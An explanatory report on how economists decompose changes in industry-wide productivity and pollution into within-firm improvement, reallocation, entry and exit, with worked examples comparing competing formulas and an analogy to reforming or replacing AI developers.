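# Reforming or replacing firms: how industries improve, and what this implies for safer AI development

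## Four ways an industry's average can improve

When an industry becomes cleaner, safer or more productive, either the firms in it have changed or business has passed to different firms. Economists tell the two apart with a decomposition, an accounting identity that splits the change in an industry's average into parts that add up to the whole. They built the first ones for productivity (output from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials) and later adapted them to pollution. People who want artificial intelligence developed more safely face a similar choice between trying to change the companies now building it and trying to get other companies to build it instead.

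Manufacturing is the usual example. Between 1990 and 2008, US factories cut their emissions of most air pollutants by 52 to 69 percent while shipping 35 percent more goods, according to figures collected from earlier studies in *Environmental Regulations and the Clean-Up of Manufacturing* (Najjar and Cherniwchan, 2017). European factories cut theirs by 23 to 59 percent from 1995 to 2008 while shipping 37 percent more, and Canada's record looks similar. Most of the drop came from individual industries polluting less per unit of output, and little came from a shift toward cleaner industries. But an industry such as steel could pollute less per unit because every plant fitted better filters, or because the dirtiest plants closed and none fitted better filters.

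### The weighted average

To make the question precise, give every firm a score and a share. The score is whatever one cares about: productivity, accidents per million hours worked, or emissions intensity, which is pollution per unit of output. The share is the firm's portion of the industry's output, employment, revenue or users, and it serves as the firm's weight. The industry average is the sum of each firm's share times its score:

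P = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Here sᵢ is firm i's market share, pᵢ is its score, and the shares add up to 1. An improvement at a firm with half the market therefore raises the average fifty times as much as the same improvement at a firm with 1 percent.

Suppose an industry has three firms. Firms A and B each produce 40 percent of the output, with emissions intensities of 9 and 5. Firm C produces the other 20 percent, with an intensity of 12. The average is 8. Any one of the four events below would lower it to 7.

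| Channel | What happens | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Within-firm change | C re-equips and cuts its intensity from 12 to 7 | 0.40×9 + 0.40×5 + 0.20×7 = 7 |
| Reallocation | A loses 25 points of market share to B, and no firm changes its methods | 0.15×9 + 0.65×5 + 0.20×12 = 7 |
| Entry | A new firm, D, with an intensity of 3, takes a fifth of every firm's business | 0.32×9 + 0.32×5 + 0.16×12 + 0.20×3 = 7 |
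| Exit | C closes, and A and B pick up half its business each | 0.50×9 + 0.50×5 = 7 |

Someone who sees only the industry average cannot tell which of these happened. Each channel can also make the average worse. For example, average pollution rises when a firm dirtier than average enters or a cleaner one closes. Economists often add the contributions of entry and exit and call the sum net entry.

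In real industries, several channels operate at once and can cancel each other out. *The Curious Case of the Missing Chinese Emissions* (Rodrigue, Sheng and Tan, 2020) estimates that better technology reduced the growth of Chinese manufacturers' sulfur dioxide emissions by 14 percent between 2000 and 2005, but that reallocation offset the entire reduction. By contrast, *Productivity Dynamics* (1992), a Census Bureau working paper on large plants, finds that aggregate productivity in a group of American manufacturing industries rose substantially between 1972 and 1986, while the average plant's productivity fell or stood still. This is possible only if the more productive plants came to make up a larger share of their industries.

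How the average is weighted also matters when firms exit. *Are Exporters Mother Nature's Best Friends?* (Holladay 2010) links import competition to the exit of the smallest and most pollution-intensive American plants. Because those plants were small, their closure would lower the industry's output-weighted average pollution intensity less than their own pollution intensity suggests.

### Where the accounting came from

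Much of the older analysis of productivity assumed that plants were identical and responded in the same way to whatever affected their industry, as Baily, Hulten and Campbell observed in *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants* (1992). This assumption lets an economist reason about a single "representative firm", but it also rules out three of the four channels. If every plant is equally productive, the average doesn't change when output moves from one plant to another or when a new plant replaces an old one.

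Baily and colleagues had Census Bureau records that followed individual plants. The plants differed greatly, and both those that entered and those that left included some with high productivity and some with low. The economists sorted the plants of 23 industries into stayers, entrants and exits between one census and the next. They then split the stayers' contribution into the plants' own improvement, with output shares held fixed, and the movement of output among them. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, credit them with the first breakdown of an aggregate productivity change into these four components.

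From 1982 to 1987, productivity in the 23 industries rose by 15.6 percent. The stayers' own improvement contributed 13.5 points and the shift of output among them 3.2, while entry and exit together subtracted about 1 point. In the preceding five years, which ended in a deep recession, the stayers' own productivity fell, but the industries still gained 2.4 percent because output moved to better plants and net entry added a little. Without the computer industry, which had enormous measured gains, that 2.4 percent gain becomes a loss of 3.2 percent. The shift of output toward better plants raised productivity in every industry in every period studied.

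Entry and exit play a small part in these figures partly because the window is only five years. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, report that plants less than a year old held about 1 percent of US manufacturing employment, while plants opened within the past ten years held 26 percent. New plants can therefore contribute far more over a long window. The sample may also be a factor, since Baily and colleagues used plants from an annual survey and warned that this could understate the role of small entrants. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026), in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, have since shown more generally that applying a decomposition to sample data biases the results.

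The numbers for 1982 to 1987 don't hold generally. Across the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, improvement within plants accounted for between 23 and 100 percent of the growth in multifactor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined, not just labor). The share depends on the country, period and industry, and on which of several competing formulas the researchers used.

From the early 1990s, environmental economists used a coarser split, dividing changes in a country's emissions into the scale of its economy, the mix of its industries, and "technique", meaning each industry's emissions intensity. Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor (2016), in *Trade and the Environment*, break technique down further by writing an industry's intensity as the weighted average of its firms' intensities, which gives the same channels as the productivity work. Holladay and LaPLue (2020), in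 *Decomposing Changes in Establishment Level Emissions with Entry and Exit*, applied all four channels to American factories. For volatile organic compounds, solvents and fuel vapors that help form smog, they attribute nearly two-thirds of the fall in intensity to factories becoming cleaner and the other third to reallocation toward cleaner factories. Nobody seems to have done the same for accident rates or any other direct measure of safety, so this report's claims about safety below are by analogy.

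### Firms, plants and products

The answer also depends on whether one counts plants, firms or products. A plant is a single site, such as a factory. A firm is a business that owns one or more plants, and its products are the things it sells.

If a steelmaker closes an old mill and opens a cleaner one, a researcher who counts plants records an exit and an entry, while one who counts firms records a change within the firm. Baily and colleagues counted plants, so some of the entry and exit they recorded may look like reform from the owner's point of view. Some of the plants they counted as exits had not closed but had switched to making goods that belong to another industry.

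The difference between counting products and counting firms matters even more for AI. A developer may release a new model every few months and retire an old one. Each release or retirement is an entry or exit if we count products, but within-firm change if we count firms. The industry could go for years with hardly any entry or exit among its leading firms.

Measuring by firm also has a weakness. Cherniwchan and colleagues explain that a firm's emissions intensity can fall even if none of its plants has become cleaner. The firm may outsource its dirtiest tasks at home or abroad, or rely more on its cleaner ones. It may also raise its markup, which increases the value of its output and so lowers pollution per dollar. Plant-level data do not fully solve this problem. Holladay and LaPLue found that factories that cut their discharges to water also tended to send more waste to public treatment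 works off site. In such cases, part of the apparent improvement is pollution that has moved outside the firm or plant being measured.

### Policies act on different channels

Operating rules, training and audits act on existing firms. Public procurement and disclosure act on market shares by steering buyers toward firms with better scores. Licensing, forced closure and financial support for new firms act on entry and exit. A government that misreads the source of a past improvement may therefore pick the wrong instrument for the next one. Cherniwchan and colleagues give the example of an industry whose emissions intensity falls after regulators tighten a rule. This can happen without any firm becoming cleaner, if the dirty ones lose business or leave the industry. A government that overlooks this possibility may wrongly conclude that firms clean up readily under pressure.

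The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a US federal program, offers small manufacturers assessment, training and technical help on the premise that existing plants can improve a lot. Long, Dziczek and colleagues (2008) asked whether large improvements are realistic and how often plants move far within their industry. If they seldom do, the money might be better spent helping good plants expand. That depends on what keeps plants from improving and what keeps good ones from expanding. *Boosting Productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a World Bank report, ties within-firm gains to managers' skill, workers' skill and the capacity to adopt technology, and treats distortions in how resources reach firms as the main limit on reallocation.

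Baily and colleagues noted that plants close very often in successful, growing industries, and that even some highly productive plants close. They warned that policies to prevent closures, though understandable given the harm closures cause, could hinder the evolution of those industries.

A policy may also work through a channel its designers did not have in mind. Under air-quality standards that Canada agreed in 2000, provinces put stricter permit conditions on plants in targeted industries wherever the local air failed a threshold. For nitrogen oxides, the standards mostly reformed existing plants, roughly as one would expect. Najjar and Cherniwchan estimate that the average affected plant's emissions fell by 33 percent and its emissions intensity by 29 percent, with little change in output or in the number of plants. For fine particles, the standards mostly shifted or removed production.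 Emissions fell by 15 percent and output by 11 percent, and fewer plants emitted fine particles, but the average plant's emissions intensity did not change significantly. Najjar and Cherniwchan attribute the difference to the fixed cost of cleaner equipment, high for particles and low for nitrogen oxides, although they did not observe those costs directly.

### Replace, reform, or move business

Three broad positions follow from the channels. Advocates of replacement argue that better practice has to come from new firms because established organizations are slow to change their core features (sociologists call this structural inertia). Foster and colleagues describe growth models of this type, in which only new plants can adopt new technology and all growth comes through entry and exit.

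Advocates of reform answer that existing firms can retool, and that because these firms hold most of the market, even modest changes in them move the average a long way. Advocates can cite the figures for 1982 to 1987 as evidence.

Others would shift business toward the firms that already perform best, which doesn't require new firms or changes to existing ones. Baily and colleagues drew that lesson for antitrust policy, writing that "it is important to allow the better plants to get bigger".

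The debate over AI developers is similar in some ways. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues for reform, saying that objecting staff, investigative journalists and informed critics can push existing companies to do better, partly because the companies fear losing the talent they need. Some developers have asked for outside pressure themselves. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators embedded in the laboratories, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. One reason to doubt reform is distrust of the people calling for it. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. Moving customers to safer developers, a different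 way to improve the average, would require safety ratings that buyers could rely on.

Rules for existing developers would also affect who can enter the industry. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objected that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but start-ups cannot. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes a milder objection from Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe. He thinks many of the companies' safety worries are genuine, but notes that cheaper rivals are threatening their position just as they call for regulation. Strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had not been careless, raises a similar difficulty. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists among its drawbacks that it could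 curtail open-source AI.

Having fewer entrants would not necessarily be a loss for safety. A newcomer improves the weighted average only if it is safer than the firms whose business it takes, and safety advocates have long worried that small models anyone can download and customize may end up with few guardrails.

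## How competing formulas divide the credit

Whether a new firm improves its industry depends on what economists compare it with, and they have not settled on a comparison. Their formulas use the same data and produce the same total, but can produce different results on whether entry helped or hurt.

A made-up industry is enough to show this. Firms A and B operate in both periods, X exits and E enters. Higher scores are better, as with productivity. (For pollution or accident rates, a negative contribution would be the welcome kind.)

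| Firm | Share, period 1 | Score, period 1 | Share, period 2 | Score, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.4 | 70 |
| B | 0.3 | 40 | 0.4 | 50 |
| X | 0.2 | 30 | – | – |
| E | – | – | 0.2 | 55 |
| Industry average | | 48 | | 59 |

The average rises by 11 points, and the formulas below divide that rise in different ways. Firm i's share and score are sᵢ₁ and pᵢ₁ in period 1, and sᵢ₂ and pᵢ₂ in period 2. Σ means a sum over the survivors. Entrants have a combined share of sₑ in period 2 and an average score of pₑ. Exiters had a combined share of sₓ in period 1 and an average score of pₓ. P₁ and P₂ are the industry averages.

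### The original formula

As Melitz and Polanec write it, the formula of Baily and colleagues is:

P₂ − P₁ = Σ sᵢ₁(pᵢ₂ − pᵢ₁) + Σ (sᵢ₂ − sᵢ₁)pᵢ₂ + sₑpₑ − sₓpₓ

The first term, within-firm change, is each survivor's improvement weighted by its old share. A and B both improve by 10, so this term is 0.5×10 + 0.3×10 = 8. The second term, reallocation, is each survivor's change in share times its new score. A loses a tenth of the market at a score of 70 and B gains a tenth at a score of 50, so this term is −7 + 5 = −2. Entry contributes 0.2×55 = 11 and exit contributes −0.2×30 = −6. The four terms add up to 11.

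The entry and exit terms are hard to interpret separately. As long as scores are positive, the entry term is always positive, however bad the entrants are, and the exit term is always negative. The closure of X, the worst firm in the industry, therefore counts as a loss of 6 points. Adding the two terms gives a more sensible net entry of +5, but only because E and X happen to have equal shares.

Foster and colleagues point out that the formula can show gains and losses where there are none. Suppose every firm scores 50 in both periods, exiters had 20 percent of the market, and entrants now have 30 percent. Net entry still comes out at +5 and reallocation at −5, because the survivors' combined share has fallen from 80 to 70 percent. Something similar happened in Slovenia, where the number of manufacturing firms grew every year from 1995 to 2004. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2013), in *Exploring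 Reallocation’s Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, estimate that this growth alone lowered the reallocation term by an average of 5.8 percentage points a year.

### Adding a reference level

Later formulas fix this by subtracting a reference level, R, from every score. Shares add up to 1 in both periods, so the subtraction lowers both industry averages by R and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Entrants now contribute sₑ(pₑ − R), which is positive only if they score above R. Exiters contribute −sₓ(pₓ − R), which is positive only if they scored below it. What remains is to choose R, and most of the disagreement about entry and exit comes down to that choice. (In the original formula, R is zero.)

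Griliches and Regev (1992), in *Productivity and Firm Turnover in Israeli Industry*, found that most of the growth in Israeli industry's productivity between 1979 and 1988 came from changes within firms. The formula that carries their names, from the 1995 version of the study, sets R halfway between the old and new industry averages. With bars for averages over the two periods, it is:

P₂ − P₁ = Σ s̄ᵢ(pᵢ₂ − pᵢ₁) + Σ (sᵢ₂ − sᵢ₁)(p̄ᵢ − P̄) + sₑ(pₑ − P̄) − sₓ(pₓ − P̄)

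In the example, P̄ is 53.5. Within-firm change contributes 0.45×10 + 0.35×10 = +8, and reallocation contributes −0.1×(65 − 53.5) + 0.1×(45 − 53.5) = −2. Entry contributes 0.2×(55 − 53.5) = +0.3, and exit contributes −0.2×(30 − 53.5) = +4.7.

Foster and colleagues prefer the industry's old average, P₁, as the reference level. Economists call their formula FHK, after the initials of Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan:

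P₂ − P₁ = Σ sᵢ₁(pᵢ₂ − pᵢ₁) + Σ (sᵢ₂ − sᵢ₁)(pᵢ₁ − P₁) + Σ (sᵢ₂ − sᵢ₁)(pᵢ₂ − pᵢ₁) + sₑ(pₑ − P₁) − sₓ(pₓ − P₁)

The new third term, the cross term, captures simultaneous changes in a firm's share and score. It is positive when the firms that improve most also grow. Foster and colleagues separate it out, although it belongs to neither channel, because the average share in the Griliches and Regev formula already reflects some of the movement of business. As a result, that formula's within term includes some reallocation.

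With P₁ at 48, within-firm change is again 8. Reallocation is −0.1×(60 − 48) + 0.1×(40 − 48) = −2. The cross term is zero, because A and B improved equally and A lost exactly the share that B gained. Entry contributes 0.2×(55 − 48) = +1.4, and exit contributes −0.2×(30 − 48) = +3.6.

### Comparing newcomers with survivors

Olley and Pakes, in a 1996 study of telecommunications equipment makers, took a different route. Their formula doesn't follow firms over time. It splits the industry average in a single period into the simple average of all n firms' scores, m, and a covariance term that is large when the high scorers are also the big firms:

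P = m + Σ (sᵢ − 1/n)(pᵢ − m)

Here the sum runs over every firm in the industry. In period 1 the simple average is 43.3 and the covariance is 4.7, for a total of 48. In period 2 they are 58.3 and 0.7, for a total of 59. So the simple average contributes +15 to the change and the covariance contributes −4. A researcher doesn't need to know which firms entered or left, which helps when records are poor. But the +15 combines the improvement at A and B, the exit of X and the entry of E.

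Melitz and Polanec bring entry and exit back in. They first compare each group with the survivors in the same period, and then apply the Olley-Pakes split to the survivors alone. Writing Pₛ for the survivors' own weighted average, mₛ for their simple average and Cₛ for their covariance, the formula is:

P₂ − P₁ = (mₛ₂ − mₛ₁) + (Cₛ₂ − Cₛ₁) + sₑ(pₑ − Pₛ₂) + sₓ(Pₛ₁ − pₓ)

Entrants are now compared with the survivors' average in period 2, and exiters with the survivors' average in period 1. The share-weighted average of the survivors, A and B, was 52.5 in period 1 (42 points over a combined share of 0.8) and 60 in period 2. Their simple average rose from 50 to 60, which contributes +10, and their covariance fell from 2.5 to 0, which contributes −2.5. Entry contributes 0.2×(55 − 60) = −1.0, and exit contributes 0.2×(52.5 − 30) = +4.5.

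| Formula | Reference level | Within | Reallocation | Cross | Entry | Exit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | 0 | +8.0 | −2.0 | – | +11.0 | −6.0 | 11 |
| Griliches and Regev | 53.5 | +8.0 | −2.0 | – | +0.3 | +4.7 | 11 |
| FHK | 48 | +8.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +3.6 | 11 |
| Melitz and Polanec | 60 for entry, 52.5 for exit | +10.0 | −2.5 | – | −1.0 | +4.5 | 11 |

Entrant E's contribution changes sign because its score of 55 is above the industry's earlier score of 48 and the 53.5 benchmark, but below the surviving firms' current score of 60.

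Melitz and Polanec argue that a newcomer should not get credit for progress that every firm has made. Suppose every firm scores 50 in period 1 and 60 in period 2, and a fifth of the market passes from exiters to entrants. The industry improves by 10 points, as it would have with no turnover. FHK attributes 2 of those points to entry, and the Griliches and Regev formula attributes 1 to entry and 1 to exit. Only the Melitz and Polanec formula gives zero for both. The older formulas overstate the contribution of net entry by more when survivors improve faster, and would understate it in an industry that is getting worse.

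Zeng (2020), in *Frontier firms, inefficiency and productivity dynamics*, describes a proposal by Baldwin and Gu to set R at the average score of the exiting firms instead of the survivors' average, on the grounds that new firms take the places of those that leave. E then contributes 0.2×(55 − 30) = +5 and exit contributes nothing. This comparison shows whether newcomers are better than the firms they displaced, while the survivors' average shows whether they are as good as the firms that stayed.

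The Melitz and Polanec formula also has a weakness in how it treats surviving firms. Its simple average gives a firm with 90 percent of the market the same weight as one with 10 percent. Suppose two such firms both score 50, and the larger one improves to 60 while market shares stay the same. The industry average rises by 9, but the simple average rises by only 5. The formula assigns the other 4 points to the covariance, which economists usually read as reallocation, even though neither firm's share changed. This may matter little with thousands of firms, but it could badly mislead in an industry with a few giant firms. A formula by Diewert and Fox, which Zeng favors, avoids the problem. It has the same entry and exit terms, but weights each survivor's improvement by its average share among survivors. For the two firms above, it gives 9 points of within-firm change and no reallocation.

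### The same identity in biology

Biologists have an identity of the same kind, the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One comes from some individuals leaving more offspring than others (selection), and the other from offspring differing from their parents (transmission):

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, w is an individual's number of offspring relative to the population's mean, Cov is the covariance and E is the average over the parents. For firms, z is the score and w is the firm's new share divided by its old share. Of the business A and B did between them, A had 62.5 percent and B had 37.5 percent in period 1, and each had half in period 2. Selection contributes −0.125×60 + 0.125×40 = −2.5 points and transmission contributes 0.5×10 + 0.5×10 = +10, which add up to the 7.5-point rise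 in their joint average.

For surviving firms, the Price equation is the original formula with the periods swapped, except that it uses shares of the survivors' joint business. It multiplies changes in share by old scores and changes in score by new shares, whereas Baily and colleagues use new scores for the first and old shares for the second. The equation handles exit easily, because a firm that closes is a parent with no offspring. An entrant has no parent in period 1, so the basic equation needs an extra term for it, which again requires a reference level.

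### Slovenia, 1995 to 2000

Melitz and Polanec tested how much the choice of formula matters using data on Slovenia's manufacturing firms. The country had recently freed prices and wages, allowed private firms to enter and begun to privatize state companies. Of the roughly 3,900 firms active in 1995, about 2,700 survived to 2000 and about 1,200 exited, while 1,900 entered.

The economists measured value added per worker (sales minus bought-in materials and services, divided by employment) and weighted firms by employment. They took logarithms, so the results are in log points. A gain of 50 log points at a firm means its productivity rose by about 65 percent. The industry's average rose by 50.3 log points over the five years.

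| Formula | Survivors | Entry | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHK | +34.47 | +9.90 | +5.96 | 50.33 |
| Griliches and Regev | +34.65 | +4.08 | +11.60 | 50.33 |
| Melitz and Polanec | +44.90 | −2.25 | +7.68 | 50.33 |

Depending on the formula, entry added 9.9 points, added 4.1 points or subtracted 2.3 points. New firms were less productive than survivors in every year of the period, so they lowered the average each year. But productivity rose so fast that they were still well above the 1995 average. By 2000, survivors were about 53 log points above that average, and entrants had 23 percent of employment. Multiplying the two gives roughly 12 points, which is the whole gap between the FHK figure for entry and the Melitz and Polanec figure. After a single year, when productivity had changed less, the three formulas gave similar results for entry, between −2.2 and −2.9 points.

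Any extra growth that the older formulas attribute to entry or exit reduces the amount they attribute to surviving firms. Reallocation among survivors contributed about 12 points under the Melitz and Polanec formula and about 4 under either of the others. An official who used FHK might have concluded that a fifth of Slovenia's growth came from start-ups and very little from competition among existing firms. The Melitz and Polanec formula supports nearly the opposite conclusion about the same firms in the same years.

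The division of credit also depends on how productivity is measured. Entrants used less capital per worker than survivors, which held down their output per worker. With total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labor, entry contributed +2.6 of 37.8 points under the Melitz and Polanec formula and +10.1 under FHK. When Melitz and Polanec used plain value added per worker instead of its logarithm, the contribution of exit fell from 7.7 to 4.4 points, and the reallocation share of the survivors' contribution rose from 27 to 36 percent.

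### American factories, 1977 to 1987

Foster and colleagues applied two formulas to US manufacturing plants, FHK and a version of the Griliches and Regev formula that averages over the two periods. They used each on multifactor productivity, which grew 10.2 percent over the decade, and on output per hour, which grew 21 to 26 percent depending on the weights. The figures below are percentages of the growth in the average industry.

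| Measure and weights | Formula | Within | Reallocation | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity, output weights | FHK | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| | Averaged | 65 | 10 | – | 25 |
| Output per hour, output weights | FHK | 45 | −13 | 37 | 31 |
| | Averaged | 64 | 6 | – | 31 |
| Output per hour, hours weights | FHK | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| | Averaged | 70 | 0 | – | 30 |

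For multifactor productivity, changes within plants account for 48 percent of growth under one formula and 65 percent under the averaged formula. Much of the difference comes from the large cross term, which the averaged formula divides between within-plant change and reallocation.

Net entry's share varies much less, staying between 25 and 31 percent throughout. Foster and colleagues call this result robust, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When entrants and exiters hold similar shares of the industry, the reference level nearly cancels out of their combined contribution. In the worked example, net entry is exactly 5 under both FHK and the Griliches and Regev formula. American entrants had 26 percent of manufacturing employment at the end of the decade, and exiters had held 28 percent at the start, so the two formulas were bound to give similar results. Foster and colleagues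 also report that the new plants were slightly less productive in 1987 than the continuing ones. Measured against survivors, entry would have made a small negative contribution in the United States as well, and the gain from turnover would have come from the exit of weak plants.

The Olley-Pakes formula divides the credit in a third way. The multifactor productivity index for the average industry rose from 1.62 to 1.73. The simple average across plants rose from 1.57 to 1.67, while the covariance rose only from 0.05 to 0.06. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the rise in the simple average, but the formula doesn't separate improvement by surviving plants from the replacement of worse plants by new ones.

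These results help explain why the within-plant shares vary so widely across the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed. They range from 0.23 to 1.00 for multifactor productivity and from 0.79 to 1.20 for labor productivity, where a share above 1 means that the other channels together subtracted from growth. The 0.23, for US manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, is the average of −0.12 for the first five years, which ended in a slump, and 0.58 for the next five. The same researcher got 0.54 when calculating over the full ten years. Taiwan's share is 0.94 when averaged across industries, but 0.63 for the median industry.

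Percentage shares of a small total are especially unreliable. From 1977 to 1982, American multifactor productivity grew by 2.7 percent and output per hour by 2.5 percent. Under FHK, the within-plant share was −9 percent for multifactor productivity and +122 percent for output per hour. Growth was so small that ordinary gains and losses became large percentages of it. When growth is this small, it is better to report the contributions in percentage points.

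### Errors in the data, and the choice of weights

Recording errors can also produce apparent within-firm change and reallocation. Suppose two identical plants always produce 100 units in 100 hours, but the first plant's records show 125 hours in period 1 and the second plant's records show 125 hours in period 2. The first plant's productivity then appears to rise from 80 to 100 units per 100 hours, while its share of hours appears to fall from 56 to 44 percent. The second plant shows the reverse. The industry average stays at 88.9, but FHK gives +2.2 for within-plant change, +2.2 for reallocation and −4.4 for the cross term. The Griliches and Regev formula correctly gives zero for both within-plant change and reallocation, because averaging over the two periods cancels the errors.

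Foster and colleagues explain that random errors in hours inflate the within term of FHK when hours are the weights. Random errors in output lower it when output is the weight, because a plant with overstated output appears both bigger and more productive. The American results fit this pattern. The FHK within share is 77 percent with hours weights and 45 percent with output weights, compared with 70 and 64 percent under the averaged formula.

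A negative cross term can also reflect plants that really did become more productive as they shrank, so Foster and colleagues do not conclude that the averaged formula is simply better. In 1980 the average American steelworker was at a mill with 7,000 workers, and by 1985 at one with 4,000. The mills that cut jobs became much more productive. Output per hour in the industry rose by 29.7 percent between 1977 and 1987. Under the FHK formula, 93 percent of that growth came from change within plants, and the cross term was −23 percent. An averaged formula would blend that cross term into the other channels and hide the link between shrinking and improving.

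The weights should depend on the question. Employment or hours are the natural weights for labor productivity, because the weighted average then matches the industry's total output divided by its total labor. Output weights are customary for multifactor productivity. The choice affects the results because a plant can grow in output without growing in hours. Among continuing American plants, growth in output per hour had a correlation of 0.47 with growth in output and −0.22 with growth in hours. The plants that gained share while improving are therefore partly different under the two weightings.

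Price differences between firms also cause errors. Most researchers have data on a firm's revenue but not on how many goods it makes, so they divide revenue by an industry-wide price index to estimate output. Melitz and Polanec note, citing earlier work, that new firms tend to charge less than established ones. A new firm that makes as many goods per worker as an established one but sells them for less therefore looks less productive than it is.

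### When moving workers looks like reform

Nishida and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which better data would not answer. They were puzzled by two surveys covering 25 countries, many of which had made it easier for workers and capital to move between firms. Reallocation should have boosted growth there, but the surveys, which used formulas like those of Baily and colleagues and FHK, found that most growth came from within plants. The reallocation term was negative in nine countries and the cross term in 23.

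They object that these formulas use output per worker to measure the gain from moving a worker between firms. That gain depends on marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds, which can be lower at a firm with higher output per worker.

They give an example with two plants that share 2.515 units of labor. With l units, the first plant makes 2l^0.8 and the second makes 2l^0.5, so both have diminishing returns, but returns diminish faster at the second. A barrier keeps 1.5 units of labor at the first plant and 1.015 at the second. Output per unit of labor is slightly higher at the second plant, at 1.99 against 1.84. But the marginal product of labor, the rate at which output rises as labor is added, is about 1.48 at the first plant and only 0.99 at the second. Without the barrier, labor moves to the first plant until the marginal products are equal, with 2 units at the first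 plant and 0.515 at the second. Total output rises from 4.78 to 4.92.

Output per unit of labor across the two plants rises by 0.05. Neither plant has changed its technology, so the whole gain comes from moving labor. The usual formula splits the gain into +0.26 within plants, −0.03 for reallocation and −0.18 for the cross term. The second plant's output per worker jumps because it has shed workers, and the formula counts that jump as improvement within the plant.

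Nishida and colleagues then compared the usual formulas with a method based on marginal products, using data from Chile, Colombia and Slovenia. In Colombia, within-plant growth averaged 6.0 percentage points a year under the usual formulas, and reallocation averaged 1.1 to 1.3. Under the marginal-product method, better technology at plants added 0.25 points a year, and the movement of labor, capital and materials added 3.6. In Chile, technology added about 1 point and the movement of inputs added 1.6. Reallocation of inputs was positive in 36 of the 40 country-years.

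This comparison is limited because the two methods divide different totals. One explains output per worker, and the other explains growth in output beyond the cost of additional labor and capital. The marginal-product method also requires estimating how output responds to inputs in each industry, and errors in those estimates affect the results. Nishida and colleagues caution that they looked at manufacturing in only three countries. They also tried to repair the usual formulas by correcting for prices, capital, idle capacity and longer time spans, with limited success.

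The objection is weaker for pollution and safety, where the average itself is often what matters. If production moves to a cleaner steel mill and neither mill changes its methods, pollution per ton falls, and the reallocation term measures the fall correctly. But the formulas still treat a firm's score as unaffected by changes in its share. If a careful firm takes on business so quickly that its accident rate climbs, a decomposition will record a deterioration within the firm, even though the shift of business caused it.

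### What an identity cannot show

A decomposition holds by arithmetic, whatever caused the changes. With accurate data, it can show whether surviving firms' scores rose, whether business moved toward the better survivors, and whether newcomers scored above or below a stated reference level. These facts can rule out some explanations. For example, if survivors' scores had not changed, the industry could not have improved because its existing firms reformed.

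A formula that divides the credit for an industry's improvement cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Foster and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, writing that reallocation plays an important role through net entry "at least in an accounting sense". Zeng objects more directly that a formula can be algebraically correct without measuring the real effect of entering firms, since measuring that effect would require comparing the industry with and without them.

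Nobody can observe the industry without its entrants, so estimating their effect requires an assumption about what it would have looked like. In the worked example, if survivors A and B had kept the same scores and divided the whole market in the same proportions without E, the period 2 average would have been 60, so E lowered it by 1. If X had instead stayed open with its old score and a fifth of the market, the average would have been 54, so E raised it by 5. Both assumptions fit the table of shares and scores. If E's arrival also pushed A and B to improve, its true effect was larger still.

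Zeng tries to give the terms a causal meaning by comparing the actual market with an imaginary one that has no entrants, and shows that the result equals the entry term of Diewert and Fox. The method is named after difference-in-differences studies, which compare people or firms affected by a policy with others that were not. Those studies use data on a real comparison group, whereas Zeng assumes that survivors in the imaginary market perform exactly as they did in reality, which rules out any influence of entrants on them. The derivation clarifies what the formula is meant to measure, but it isn't evidence about causes.

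Exit has a similar problem. Griliches and Regev found that Israeli firms were already less productive several years before they closed, a pattern they called the "shadow of death". Suppose a firm declines for five years and then closes. A study of the first five years counts it as a survivor that got worse, and a study of the next five counts its closure as an improvement. Someone who reads only the second study may conclude that closures drive progress, when this closure only reversed the drop in the industry's average productivity that the firm's decline had caused.

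The same caution applies to the Price equation. A trait can covary positively with number of offspring without helping its bearers reproduce, since both may result from living in a better place. Likewise, safer firms may gain customers because of their safety, or because they are well managed and also sell a better product. Publishing safety scores would help in the first case and might do nothing in the second, although the reallocation term could be the same in both.

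For the same reason, a within-firm share of 65 percent doesn't mean that 65 percent of a new rule's effect would come from existing firms improving. To estimate that, a researcher needs to compare firms that the rule covered with similar firms that it didn't, as Najjar and Cherniwchan did for Canada's air-quality standards.

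## The case for replacing firms

An organization that has fallen behind can reorganize, or it can close and leave its business to others. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that their field had concentrated on reorganization and neglected replacement. They gave several reasons why reorganizing is hard. A firm has already spent money on equipment and specialists suited to its present work, and its managers see only part of what goes on around them. A reorganization takes budget and authority away from some departments, which resist at once, while the benefits come later and are spread thinly across the firm. Over time, people come to see old agreements as the way things ought to be done. The law may keep the firm out of a new line of business, and its customers' trust may not carry over to a new role.

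These obstacles explain why a firm might change slowly, but not why slow firms should be common, since one might expect competition to eliminate them. Hannan and Freeman concluded in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that competition tends to favor organizations that are slow to change.

### Why competition might favor rigid firms

Their argument has four steps:

1. Customers, investors and public authorities prefer organizations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organization delivers about the same quality every time. An accountable one can show how it used its resources and how it reached its decisions.
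2. To be reliable and accountable, an organization must reproduce its structure from one day to the next. It needs roles, lines of authority and routines that stay in place when individual employees leave.
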